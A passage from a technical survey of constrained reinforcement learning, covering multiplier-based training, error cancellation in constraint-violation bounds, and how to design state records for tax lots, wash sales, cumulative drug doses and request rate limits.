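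An average limit doesn't require a running total either. For any q that satisfies the limit, there is a policy that produces the same probabilities using only the current state and step. An agent that doesn't track its total can therefore earn as much reward as one that does, but if the limit must hold in every run, not tracking the total can leave the agent with no reward.

When a limit only has to hold on average, the best policy may have to choose some actions at random. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2024) builds on an older result that, with N average limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most N combinations of state and step. The job example has one limit and needs one coin flip. With many states and few limits, nearly all of the agent's decisions can be deterministic.

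With CVaR and chance constraints, the agent again needs to track its running total of cost. Chow and colleagues add this total to the state because an extra unit of cost affects CVaR only in runs whose total passes the threshold ν. Their algorithm adjusts the policy, ν and a Lagrange multiplier together. They prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best overall.

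### Training with a multiplier

Linear programs become impractical when there are many states, so most large-scale work uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, the price per unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts for one or more runs with its current policy.
2. The algorithm measures the average cost of those runs, C.
3. It sets the new multiplier to max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where d is the limit and η is a step size.
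4. It improves the policy on the score "reward minus λ times cost", and the cycle starts again.

In the job example, accepting scores 40 − 20λ and declining scores 0, so the agent should accept when λ is below 2 and decline when it is above 2. Suppose η = 0.06 and the agent always switches to the best policy for the current λ. Each round of accepting then raises λ by 0.06 × (20 − 10) = 0.6, and each round of declining lowers it by 0.6. The agent accepts in the first four rounds, at λ = 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. At 2.4 it declines, which brings λ back to 1.8, so it accepts again. From then on, the cost alternates between 0 and 20.

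The average over all rounds approaches 10, but the policy keeps switching between always accepting and never accepting. A smaller step size makes λ change less but doesn't stop the switching. At exactly λ = 2, the correct value, all policies score the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin flip.

If training stops after round 1,000 in this example and the latest policy is deployed, it accepts every time and incurs a cost of 20 in every run. The classical guarantee instead covers the mixture obtained by storing every policy from training and drawing one at random for each run. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of memory and that the limit holds only on average over the draw. Any single policy in the mixture may break the limit badly.

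Training methods that change the policy gradually can swing further, because the policy lags behind the multiplier λ. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues ran such a method on a small task in which the best behaviour changes when λ passes 1. λ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. In the meantime, both λ and the constraint violation kept rising.

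### Putting the multiplier into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used a task with three locations, R0, R1 and R2. From R0, the agent moves to R1 or R2. From either of those, it stays or returns to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible at R0. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, since the agent then spends a third of its time at each location.

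The agent cannot learn to do this from any fixed pair of weights, λ_1 and λ_2. A step at R0 gives a reward of 1, a step at R1 gives λ_1, and a step at R2 gives λ_2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R0 as often as it can. If λ_1 is above 1 and larger than λ_2, it stays at R1 forever, and if λ_2 is above 1 and larger than λ_1, it stays at R2. If both weights equal 1, every policy is equally good.

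Their solution is to make the multipliers part of what the agent observes. During training, the agent sees many values of λ and learns the best behaviour for each. Once deployed, it keeps updating λ from its own recent behaviour. If it spends too little time in R1, λ_1 rises until the agent goes there and stays. Then λ_1 falls and the agent leaves.

The multiplier λ_1 is thus a running record of how far the agent's time in R1 has fallen short of the requirement. It is proportional to that shortfall, except that it can't fall below zero, which limits how far extra time in R1 can offset later shortfalls. The violation v in Yu and colleagues' method plays a similar role but has no such limit.

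When the multiplier is part of the state, the agent meets its limit through the same oscillation that spoiled training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies every requirement with a margin, the long-run time average of a single run satisfies them all with probability one. The average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far one step can be from its requirement. In their simulation of the three-location task, the share of time at R1 averaged exactly one third over all rollouts, although no single ten-step rollout had that share. In a larger task with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

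A limit that holds in every run is stronger than one that holds on average over runs, because other runs can't make up for an unlucky one. It still doesn't restrict what happens over short periods. It also requires the multiplier λ to keep being updated after training. If an operator freezes λ, the agent returns to one of the extreme policies.

As Yu and colleagues point out, the guarantee applies to a plain time average, which a limit on the discounted total does not control. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per step and an agent incurs no penalty for 50 steps, then a penalty of 2 on every step after that. Its discounted total is only about 0.1, but its long-run average is 2.

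### Error cancellation

Agents that learn in the real world cause real harm during training, so researchers also add up violations across training episodes. Let g_k be the policy's expected cost in episode k minus the limit. The signed sum is g_1 + … + g_K. The positive sum, max(g_1, 0) + … + max(g_K, 0), counts only the episodes above the limit.

For the oscillating agent in the job example, the signed sum over 1,000 rounds is 40, all of it left over from the first four rounds. The positive sum is 5,020 and keeps growing by 10 every second round. The sums differ because each round of declining cancels a round of accepting in the signed sum, which Efroni and colleagues call error cancellation.

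They proved that two algorithms based on linear programming keep the positive sum to about √K, ignoring constants and logarithms. For two algorithms based on multipliers, they could bound only the signed sum. They left open whether multiplier methods could achieve the stronger result, which matters because practitioners use these methods on large problems. Signed guarantees, such as the √T bound of Yu and colleagues, remain common.

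Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer. They replaced the straight-line penalty with a curved one, so that the agent in effect maximises

reward − max(0, λ + η(cost − d))²/(2η)

In the job example with η = 1 and λ = 0, the best policy accepts with probability 0.6 and has an expected cost of 12. The multiplier then rises by 12 − 10 = 2, and at λ = 2 the best policy is the coin flip. The curve removes the all-or-nothing response. Their algorithm keeps the positive sum to about √K, but the designer must supply a policy that stays below the limit and specify by how much. The agent first repeats this safe policy many times to learn about its environment. They argue that such a policy is often available. For example, a race car can drive slowly enough to stay on the track.

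Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, assumed only that such a policy exists. Their method rewards the agent for randomising and shrinks λ slightly at each update. The reward for randomising makes the policy change gradually as λ passes 2, so with small enough steps the process settles, though slightly off target. The final policy exceeds the limit by τλ, where τ is the strength of both adjustments. With τ = 0.1, the job example ends at a cost of about 10.2. To remove this error, τ has to shrink as training gets longer, which slows learning. The positive sum in their proof grows as K^0.93.

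That rate settles the theoretical question but guarantees little in practice. With a constant of 1, a sum of K^0.93 over a million episodes is about 380,000, or 0.38 per episode. Getting the average down to 0.01 would take more than 10^28 episodes. Their simulations went much better, with settings chosen by experiment because those from the proof were too cautious. In a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps, the new method's swings died down, while the ordinary multiplier method kept breaking the limit for as long as it ran but scored better on the signed sum.

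*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) later improved the rates to K^{6/7} and proved that the policy converges to an optimal one. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improved them to √K with a multiplier that takes only two values. The multiplier is zero when the current policy appears to satisfy the limit, and otherwise large enough that the agent can't gain by breaking the limit.

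Zuo, Wang and He (2026) train an agent against a limit stricter than the real one and relax the stricter limit as the agent learns (*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*). The gap between the two limits shrinks no faster than the errors it has to cover, so the positive sum stays nearly constant however long training lasts, while the lost reward grows as K^{5/6}.

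| Method | Growth of the positive sum | Must the designer supply a safe policy? | Does the final policy converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | √K | No | Not proved |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | Yes | Not proved |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | No | Yes |
| Kitamura and colleagues | K^{6/7} | No | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | No | Not proved |
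| Zuo and colleagues | Nearly constant | No | Yes |

A designer may still need some prior knowledge where the third column has a "no". Stradi and colleagues take the size of the safety margin as an input, and the settings in Zuo and colleagues' proofs also depend on it.

Two further papers from autumn 2026 focus on the final policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed for an error of ε from about ε^−14 to ε^−6. For an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that means a million episodes instead of 10^14. Its guarantees also cover problems with very many states, if a limited set of features describes them well. Lu and colleagues' method needs about ε^−3.5 policy updates and drops the common assumption that the agent might start in any state. Their figure doesn't count the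 exploration needed in an unknown environment, so it isn't directly comparable.

All these guarantees concern the expected cost of each episode's policy. The coin flip has an expected cost of exactly 10, so its positive sum is zero even though half its runs cost 20. Ruling out error cancellation therefore prevents a safe policy from offsetting an unsafe one, but only a limit on individual runs prevents a low-cost run from offsetting a high-cost run under the same policy.

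### One average over different budgets

Underspending on one task can also cancel out overspending on another. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a budget of 5 and half have a budget of 15. Each unit spent earns 3 on a tight-budget task and 2 on a loose-budget task, up to 15 units per task. If the designer pools the budgets into one average limit of 10, the agent earns the most by spending 15 on each tight-budget task and 5 on each loose-budget task, for a total of 45 + 10 = 55 per pair. Keeping to the stated budgets would earn 15 + 30 = 45.

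The agent triples its spending on every tight-budget task, yet the pooled average is exactly 10. This happens because a single multiplier applies the same penalty per unit to every task, so the agent spends where each unit adds the most reward, regardless of the task's budget. Separate limits, each with its own multiplier, remove that incentive. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate limit on how often runs exceed each budget.

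Averaging the limit is worse when the budgets belong to different people. A dose limit of 600 millisieverts averaged over two astronauts would let one receive 1,200 if the other stayed on the ground.

### Which harms average out

An average limit suits costs that someone pays as a total over many runs. If the 20 units in the job example are electricity, 1,000 coin-flip runs use about 10,000 units, give or take 3%, which is practically the same bill as for an agent that uses 10 units in every run. An every-run limit would therefore forbid the job and give up an average reward of 20 per run for no benefit.

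The choice depends on how the harm arises, and one system can need both kinds of limit. A power grid's energy use adds up across runs, so an average limit suits it, but Zuo and colleagues point out that overloading the grid causes mechanical and thermal stress that later restraint does not undo. They also cite automated anaesthesia, where a few severe errors can injure a patient permanently. Stradi and colleagues similarly note that a self-driving car can't compensate for a crash by driving extra carefully afterwards. Harms like these require a limit that holds in every run, or an anytime constraint if the damage can happen partway through a run.

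Like the damage budget in the previous section, an every-run limit rules out any policy with even a tiny risk of exceeding it. In many real environments, every useful policy carries some risk, so a chance constraint or a CVaR limit is more realistic. CVaR is the better choice if larger excesses do more harm.

Müller and colleagues observe in their 2024 paper that an agent learning by trial and error can't know an action is unsafe until it tries it, unless somebody tells it more about the environment. They therefore promise that their method will be approximately safe in most episodes. A designer who needs safety from the first episode must supply a safe policy or a reliable model before training starts.

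## What must the record contain for taxes, doses and request rates?

The budgets in the previous sections need only a running total of costs. Many real penalties need a different record. The tax on a share sale depends on which shares the investor sells. The body clears some drugs within days but may never repair the damage they caused. A web server may set each user's request count back to zero every hour. For each penalty, a designer has to decide what the record holds, how actions change it, and how to calculate the charge from it. A shorter record is easier to learn from, but some of the charges calculated from it will be wrong.

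### Tax lots

A tax lot is a batch of shares that an investor bought together. *Tax-Aware Portfolio Construction via Convex Optimization* (Moehle, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2021) describes each lot by its number of shares, acquisition date and cost basis, the price paid per share. The holding period, from acquisition to sale, must exceed a year for the lower, long-term tax rate to apply.

A purchase adds a lot to the record. A sale takes shares out of one or more lots, and an empty lot drops out. Every day that passes adds a day to each holding period. If the investor sells s dollars' worth of shares from a lot with basis b, and the current price is p, the charge is

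tax = ρ × (1 − b/p) × s

where ρ is the long-term or short-term rate. The factor (1 − b/p) is the share of the price that is gain. A sale that draws on several lots adds up their charges. If the lot has lost value, the charge is negative, because a loss reduces the tax on other gains.

Suppose an investor bought one share at $50 and another at $90, and the price is now $100. Selling one share gives a taxable gain of $50 or $10, depending on which share is sold. A record that kept only the average purchase price, $70, would give a gain of $30 for either share.

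The tax depends on the holding period as well as the basis. Moehle and colleagues use the top US rates, 23.8% for long-term gains and 40.8% for short-term ones. If the $50 share is long-term and the $90 share is short-term, the tax is $11.90 on the $50 share and $4.08 on the $90 share. If the newer share had cost $65, its $35 gain would still be smaller than the older share's $50 gain, but the tax on it would be higher, at $14.28. An investor who always sells the shares with the highest basis would therefore pay more tax than necessary. Moehle and colleagues sell from the lot with the lowest tax per dollar first, which minimises the tax due on that sale.

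The order of sales doesn't change the total gain, which is $60 if the investor eventually sells both of the original shares at $100. The gains are $10 and then $50, $50 and then $10, or $30 twice. Lots matter because they determine when the tax is due and at which rate. An investor who postpones a tax bill can keep the money invested, and a short-term lot may become long-term in the meantime. Moehle and colleagues cite a 1983 result by the economist George Constantinides that, for a single asset the investor may buy back freely, the best plan is to sell whatever has lost value and hold whatever has gained.

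They tested a strategy of this sort on twelve overlapping six-year stretches of US stock prices. In the test they describe in detail, the portfolio followed the S&P 500 closely while collecting deductible losses, even when the market was rising. Losses became scarcer as the portfolio aged, because more of its lots had risen above their purchase price. Two investors with identical shares can therefore have very different tax savings available, depending on when they bought them.

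Lots alone still don't determine the final tax bill. Because of the income brackets and the limit on deducting losses, an exact record would also need the year's gains and losses so far, other income, and any losses carried over. The formula above doesn't need these because it assumes that rates are fixed and that every loss reduces tax immediately. Annual totals also reset each January, which gives investors a reason to delay a gain by a few weeks, much as the simulated workers in a later section shift income between tax periods.

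### Wash sales

Without some restriction, an investor could sell shares at a loss, claim the deduction and buy them back the next day. The US wash-sale rule prevents this. Bradford (2016), in *Foundations for Wash Sales*, sets it out with three prices:

1. The investor buys shares at price p_1.
2. The investor later sells them at a lower price, p_2.
3. Within 30 days before or after that sale, the investor buys substantially the same security at price p_3.
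4. The investor may not deduct the loss, p_1 − p_2. The basis of the new shares becomes p_3 + (p_1 − p_2), and their holding period runs from the original purchase.

Suppose an investor buys a share at $100, sells it at $80 on 1 March and buys it back at $85 on 20 March. On 1 March the investor seems to have a deductible loss of $20. The purchase on 20 March cancels the deduction and gives the new share a basis of $105. If the investor later sells at $110, the taxable gain is $5, which equals the total profit from a $20 loss followed by a $25 gain. The rule therefore only delays the deduction.

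When an investor sells at a loss, the tax charge depends on what they buy in the 30 days before and after the sale, so nobody can be certain of the charge on the day of the sale. The record must therefore include recent purchases, recent sales at a loss and unsold lots.

With those additions, a designer can still write a Markovian reward. When the agent sells at a loss, it receives the tax saving. If it buys the shares back too soon, it repays the saving at that step, and the new lot gets the higher basis. At a 25% tax rate, the agent in the example receives $5 at the sale and repays it at the repurchase. This method follows Nägele and colleagues, who set each step's charge to the change in the running total.

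A designer can also restrict the agent's actions so that the rule never applies. Moehle and colleagues trade on the first business day more than 31 days after the last trade, and they never buy and sell the same asset on the same day. No purchase then falls within 30 days of a sale at a loss, so they can leave pending losses out of the record. However, the investor cannot trade at other times.

An agent that ignored the rule would probably trigger it often. Bradford imagines 14 purchases and 14 sales of one security, scattered at random over the 252 trading days of a year. There is a 54% chance that at least one purchase and one sale fall on the same day. The rule's actual window covers 30 days on either side, so trades on different days can also trigger it, but it affects only sales at a loss.

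*Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd, 2026) used a full trading record to measure how much tax costs a frequent trader. It simulated several investment strategies from 2006 to 2026, tracked every lot and applied the wash-sale rule. Many of the losses fell inside the rule's 30-day window because the strategies traded monthly. The most successful strategy earned 11.6% a year before tax and 7.5% after tax in the top bracket. An investor who bought and held a fund tracking the S&P 500 would have earned 10.8% before tax and 9.2% after, even with the whole gain taxed at the end. Although the active strategy's after-tax return was lower, it still had the better return for the risk taken, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.64 after tax against 0.38.

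Their strategies ignored tax when choosing trades, so an agent that considered it might keep more of its return. The study also had to include details that the basic formula leaves out. For example, the US taxes long-term gains on the gold fund as gains on a collectible, at a higher rate than for shares. When the simulated investor reinvested a dividend, the basis had to rise by the amount of the dividend, or the investor would have paid tax on that money twice.

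### Replacing lots with averages

A list of lots can grow with every purchase. Huang (2019), in *Taxable Stock Trading with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered an exact tax record too large for reinforcement learning and replaced it with two numbers, the average basis b and the average holding period h. If an agent with n shares buys m more at price p, the new average basis is

b_new = (n × b + m × p)/(n + m)

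A sale leaves b unchanged. The average holding period works in a similar way, with each purchase weighted by what it cost.

Huang gives the example of an investor who bought 300 shares at $200 two years ago and 100 shares at $300 six months ago, and who now sells all 400 at $350. The average basis is $225 and the average holding period is more than a year, so the whole $50,000 gain counts as long-term. At Huang's long-term rate of 15%, the tax is $7,500. Under the lot formula, the older shares have a gain of $45,000 taxed at 15% and the newer ones a gain of $5,000 taxed at the short-term rate of 25%, for a total tax of $8,000. Averaging understates the tax by $500 because it applies the long-term rate to the gain on the newer shares.

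If the investor sells only 100 shares, the tax computed from the averages is $1,875. With separate lots, the investor could choose to sell old shares and pay $2,250, or sell new ones and pay $1,250. An agent that sees only the averages can't learn to make that choice, because its record doesn't distinguish old shares from new ones.

In Huang's experiment, an agent traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500, using daily prices from November 2008 to November 2018. Each run lasted five years. Without tax, the trained agent had an average return of 0.44. With tax, the same policy's return fell to 0.05. An agent trained with tax in the reward reached 0.13. Huang concludes that ignoring tax during training costs 62% of the achievable return.

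That result is good evidence that the reward should include tax, but it doesn't test averaging. The agent could hold only 100 shares, none, or a short position of 100 (borrowed shares that it had sold and would have to buy back). It could never add to an existing holding, so it never had two lots at once, and its average basis was its latest entry price. The experiment also had no agent that paid tax but couldn't see its basis, so it doesn't show how much the record itself contributed. Huang mentions no separate test period, so the returns may partly reflect fitting to one decade of prices.

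The simulation also gave the agent a 25% tax rebate on every loss and had no wash-sale rule. The agent could have sold at a loss, bought back the next day, and collected a rebate that a real investor would not get.

Some designers replace the tax with a rough signal. *A Three-Phase Foundation Model for Tax-Aware Personalized Portfolio Management* (Pishehvar, 2026) trains one portfolio model for six investment goals. For investors who want only long-term gains, the reward subtracts 0.15 for each sale of a position held for less than 365 days. Computing this penalty requires the holding period but not the cost basis. A sale with a $10 gain therefore receives the same penalty as one with a $10,000 gain or one at a loss, even though a loss would normally reduce the investor's tax.

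The reward for collecting tax losses adds a bonus for each position that is below its purchase price and less than a year old, and the bonus is three times as large from October to December. As printed, the formula doesn't require a sale, so an agent could earn the bonus just by holding these positions.

Pishehvar's *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (2026) describes an app that is built on this model and has no real users yet. Its database stores the date, basis and size of every lot, but the trained policy doesn't read it. A separate layer works out the tax on a proposed trade and can block the trade. In one example, an investor has 50 shares bought at $133.26 each and now worth $190.38 each, and the lot will become long-term in 26 days. Selling now would leave a profit of $2,170 after tax, while waiting would leave $2,427 if the price stayed the same, so the app recommends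 holding.

A check of this kind can stop an expensive sale, but it comes too late to help the policy plan its purchases and sales around tax. The backtests also don't show how well the system handles tax over time, because they cover only 14 to 90 days and no share bought during a test could have become long-term before it ended.

### Doses that add up and doses that wear off

Some harm from drugs and radiation accumulates over a lifetime, and some passes. For lasting harm, the natural record is the lifetime total D. If x_t is the dose at step t,

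D_{t+1} = D_t + x_t

For harm that passes, a better record is a level C that decays between doses:

C_{t+1} = q × C_t + x_t

Here q is the fraction of the drug that remains after one step, between 0 and 1. If q is 0.5 and the patient receives a dose of 5 at every step, the level C climbs towards 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 and never exceeds it. A limit of 10 on the level therefore restricts how fast the patient receives the drug but allows a dose of 5 at every step indefinitely, whereas the same limit on the lifetime total allows only two such doses.

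The record must include the lifetime dose of both doxorubicin, which can damage the heart, and radiation, which can cause cancer. Suppose a patient who has received 400 mg of doxorubicin per square metre returns for treatment a year later. The drug has long since left the body, so a decaying record would be close to zero, and an agent using it would treat the next 50 mg as if it were the first. Similarly, time on the ground doesn't restore any of an astronaut's career radiation allowance.

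Using a lifetime total for temporary harm leads to the opposite mistake. If a drug lowers a patient's blood-cell count for two weeks and the count then recovers, an agent that keeps adding up the doses might refuse a treatment that has become safe again.

A penalty can be based on the right record and still rise at the wrong rate. At the midpoints of Pfizer's ranges, the risk is 1.5% at a total of 300 mg per square metre, 4% at 400 and 6.5% at 450. If a designer sets a fixed penalty per milligram that adds up to the correct 6.5% at 450, each 50 mg adds about 0.7 percentage points. The real increase averages 0.25 points per 50 mg over the first 300 mg, and is 2.5 points from 400 to 450. The fixed penalty is therefore almost three times the real increase in risk for the early doses, and less than a third of it for the last 50 mg.

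A full specification for doxorubicin would record the lifetime total dose D and penalize a new dose x by f(D + x) − f(D), as in the first section. A hospital could also refuse any dose that took D above a fixed maximum. Temporary side effects would need a separate record, such as a drug level or a blood-cell count.

### What chemotherapy agents are penalized for

Two studies that trained chemotherapy agents in simulation, seven years apart, both leave the lifetime total out.

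Tordesillas and Arbelaiz (2019), in *Personalized Cancer Chemotherapy Schedule*, simulate a patient with four quantities: normal cells N, tumour cells T, immune cells I and the drug concentration. The drug decays quickly, so that about 37% remains after one day and less than 1% after five. The agent sets the infusion rate every 0.3 days, and its reward at each step is

0.3 × (−T − 0.5 × [N < 0.4] − 0.5 × [I < 0.4])

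where each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The patient starts with N and I at 1. The reward penalizes the agent for the tumour and for letting healthy cells fall too low, but attaches no cost to the drug itself.

In a preliminary version without the two healthy-cell terms, the agents gave the maximum dose until the tumour was gone. With those terms, they started at the maximum and then cut back to about a quarter of it, and the tumour disappeared in around 15 days. When the tumour grew at a rate of 1.55 instead of the expected 1.5, the agents still eliminated it but a schedule computed in advance didn't, and at 1.6 both the agents and the schedule failed.

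This design makes sense for harm to blood and immune cells because the cell counts already serve as a running record. Each dose lowers them, and they recover over time. A patient who has just had a large dose has fewer immune cells, and the agent can respond to that. But the design can't represent lasting damage to the heart. A patient on a tenth course of treatment whose cells have recovered would look the same to the agent as a patient on the first.

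The penalty is also flat below the threshold of 0.4, so a count of 0.39 brings the same penalty as 0.01. Once the count is below the threshold, the agent's only reason to limit further damage is to get back above it sooner.

In *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning*, Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026) add a penalty of 4,000 for each unit of drug, as a stand-in for toxicity. The total penalty also includes the size of the tumour during treatment and at the end. Their simulated tumour has 21 groups of cells, from the most sensitive to the most resistant, and treatment lasts ten years.

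This penalty acts like a fixed Lagrange multiplier. It is 4,000 for each further unit, whether the patient has already received one unit or 25, and no total is forbidden. The agent's state contains only the 21 cell groups, so it has no record of past doses. To represent heart damage, a designer would have to add D to the state and make the penalty rise with D.

On a standard simulated patient, both agents shrank the tumour about as much as a plan computed in advance by classical optimal control, which shrank it by 87.7%. The agent that could choose any dose up to the maximum achieved 89.1%, and the one limited to seven dose levels achieved 86.9%. On 100 virtual patients whose tumours differed slightly in growth and drug sensitivity, the two agents averaged 84.1% and 82.8%. The agent with seven dose levels gave total doses that varied less between patients.

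These figures depend on the agent seeing all 21 groups of cells exactly, which Kidane and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The figures are also little use for judging toxicity, because the simulation has no organ the drug could damage. Two studies are too few to show how common this gap is in the field, but neither agent, as trained, would be suitable for a drug with a lifetime limit.

### Counting requests

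For a limit of 100 requests a minute, the simplest record is a count over a fixed window. The server divides time into minutes and keeps a count c for the current one. When a new minute starts, c returns to 0. If c is below 100 when a request arrives, the server admits it and adds 1 to c. Otherwise it refuses the request.

The weakness is at the boundary between two windows. A program can send 100 requests in the last tenth of a second of one minute and 100 more in the first tenth of a second of the next. Neither window exceeds the limit of 100, so the server admits all 200 within a fifth of a second. If the limit was meant to protect the server from sudden load, it has let through twice the intended amount.

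A sliding window closes this gap by storing a timestamp for every admitted request. When a request arrives at time t, the server deletes all timestamps older than t − 60 seconds. If fewer than 100 remain, it admits the request and stores t. No 60-second period can then contain more than 100 admitted requests. The record can hold up to 100 timestamps per user, or up to 5,000 for an hourly limit of 5,000 requests.

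A version that needs less storage keeps only the counts for the current minute and the previous one, and treats the previous minute's requests as evenly spread. Fifteen seconds into a new minute, three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the server estimates recent use as 0.75 times the old count plus the new count. This prevents the sudden burst of 200 because the old count still applies in full right after the boundary.

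But the estimate can be too low or too high. If a program sent 100 requests in the last second of the previous minute, the server would gradually admit more during the new one, up to 98 by the 59th second, so nearly 200 requests would fall within 60 seconds. If the program had instead sent its 100 requests at the start of the previous minute, the server would still refuse some of its requests long after the true 60-second count had dropped to zero.

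A token bucket takes a different approach. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Edge Offloading for Image Classification Under Rate Limit*, give its update rule as

n_{t+1} = min(b, n_t − a_t + r)

Here n_t is the number of tokens in the bucket, b is the bucket's capacity and r is the number of tokens added per unit of time. The action a_t is 1 if the agent sends a request and 0 if it doesn't. Each request uses one token, so the agent can send a request only when n_t is at least 1.

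Under this rule, the agent can send at most b + rT requests in any period of length T. The bucket holds at most b tokens at the start of the period and gains at most rT more. Each request uses one token, and the count can't fall below zero.

In any minute, a bucket can admit up to its capacity b plus that minute's refill. With b = 100 and a refill of 100 a minute, a full bucket can admit 100 requests at once and 200 over the minute. With b = 10 and the same refill, the maximum is 10 at once and 110 over the minute. To guarantee no more than 100 in any minute, the designer could keep b = 10 and lower the refill to 90 a minute.

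The number of missing tokens in a token bucket, b − n_t, resembles the decaying drug level in that it rises with each request and falls back over time. But it falls by a fixed amount per step, whereas the drug level falls by a fixed proportion.

### Spending tokens well

How an agent should act under a token bucket depends on how many tokens are left. Qiu and colleagues study cameras that classify images. A camera can use its own small classifier or use a token to send the image to a more accurate one on a server. For about 70% of their test images both classifiers are right, and for 4% both do poorly, so sending these images wastes tokens. The remaining 26% are worth sending because only the server's classifier gets them right. The camera has to estimate which images those are from its own classifier's confidence.

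According to *Real-Time Edge Classification* (2020), if each image is an independent random draw, the best policy depends only on the current image and the number of tokens left. An image that isn't worth a token when only one is left may be worth one when the bucket is full, because any new tokens would go to waste.

Real images tend to come in runs, such as many hard ones during a dark hour. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained an agent that also sees how recent images arrived and how useful it would have been to send them. In most tests the bucket held up to 4 tokens and gained 0.1 per time slot, so the record is a whole number from 1 to 40 when counted in tenths of a token.

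Learning with that record also takes little data, because the camera's choices affect the number of tokens in a known way and don't affect which images arrive. The agent can therefore use one recorded sequence of images to update its estimates for every possible number of tokens at once, much as Yu and colleagues' algorithm shares data across values of the accumulated violation.

The agent did better than a policy that used only the current image and the number of tokens left, which in turn did better than a policy that sent every image above a fixed threshold. When the rate of arriving images varied, the gap between the fixed-threshold policy and the simpler token-aware policy was larger than the gap between the token-aware policy and the agent. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the record at all, and a smaller part came from predicting what would arrive next.

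The agents also learned to avoid wasting tokens. Qiu and colleagues trained one version on images that came in runs and another on images in random order. During a long stretch of images that were barely worth sending, the first version sent 24 and the second sent one, apparently waiting for better images that didn't come. Over the whole test, the first version had an error rate of 24.7% and the second 25.3%.

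Under a fixed window, unused requests expire at the end of each minute, so a far-sighted agent would use up whatever was left just before the reset and have a full allowance moments later. It could therefore cause a burst of requests around the reset just by making good use of its allowance, without trying to get around the limit.

### Size, forgetting and later revisions

| Record | What it stores | When the past stops counting | Can a later action change an earlier charge? |
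|---|---|---|---|
| Tax lots with the wash-sale rule | Every unsold lot, plus purchases and loss-making sales from the last 30 days | When the investor sells the lot and any 30-day period has passed | Yes |
| Average basis and holding period | The number of shares and two averages | When the investor sells everything | No |
| Lifetime dose | One number | Never | No |
| Decaying drug level | One number | Gradually | No |
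| Fixed window | A count and the time of the next reset | All at once, at the reset | No |
| Sliding window | Up to 100 times, for a limit of 100 | One request at a time, after a minute | No |
| Token bucket | One number | Gradually, as tokens return | No |

The tax record is the only one with no natural limit on its size. An investor who buys one fund every month for 20 years and never sells has 240 lots, each with a quantity, a date and a basis. Many neural networks need an input of fixed length, so the designer may want to compress the record. Once a lot is long-term, its exact date no longer affects the rate, so the designer can drop the date and merge long-term lots that have the same basis without affecting the tax. Merging lots with different bases loses information, because it removes the investor's choice of which gain to take first.

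How long a record should keep past actions depends on how long their harm lasts. A request that a server handled an hour ago puts no load on it now, so resetting the count does no harm apart from allowing a burst of requests around the reset. Radiation from ten years ago still adds to an astronaut's cancer risk, so a record that reset every year would allow small doses to add up to a harmful career total.

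The wash-sale rule complicates training in a way the other records don't, because an agent may receive a tax saving and have to repay it up to 30 days later. An algorithm that gives too little weight to later rewards will therefore overvalue selling at a loss. If a run stops ten days after such a sale, the agent also keeps the saving even if it was about to buy the shares back. To prevent this, the designer can continue the accounts for another 30 days or forbid loss-making sales near the end of the run. Devanathan and colleagues deal with a related problem, untaxed gains, by selling the whole portfolio at the end of their simulation and charging the tax then.

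A dose record can also change later, such as when a hospital learns that a patient had earlier treatment elsewhere. Correcting D raises the penalty for the next dose and may show that the last few doses were more dangerous than they appeared from the agent's record. Those doses can't be reversed the way a tax deduction can, so the agent needs the patient's full history before it starts.

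## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to stay within a running limit?

Once a designer has chosen what to record and what limit to set, an agent still has to learn to act on them. Researchers have tested this mainly on simulated robots and small grid worlds. In some experiments the agent receives a cost at each step and has a stated budget. In others it has to infer the rule from labelled runs, an expert's behaviour or its own rewards. These experiments date from 2020 to 2024, so they are better evidence of why methods fail than of how often the best agents of 2026 exceed a limit.

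### Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019, and it became a standard test for agents with cost limits. A simulated robot earns reward for a task such as reaching a goal, pressing a button or pushing a box. Hazard zones lie in the way, and each step inside one adds to the run's cost. The robot can drive through hazards, so the quickest route often has the highest cost. Researchers often set the limit on a run's total cost at 25.

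The robot senses nearby hazards with simulated lidar, but its standard state doesn't include the cost accumulated so far. The policy therefore receives the same input at a given place whether the robot has accumulated 2 units of cost or 24.

### The spread of cost across runs

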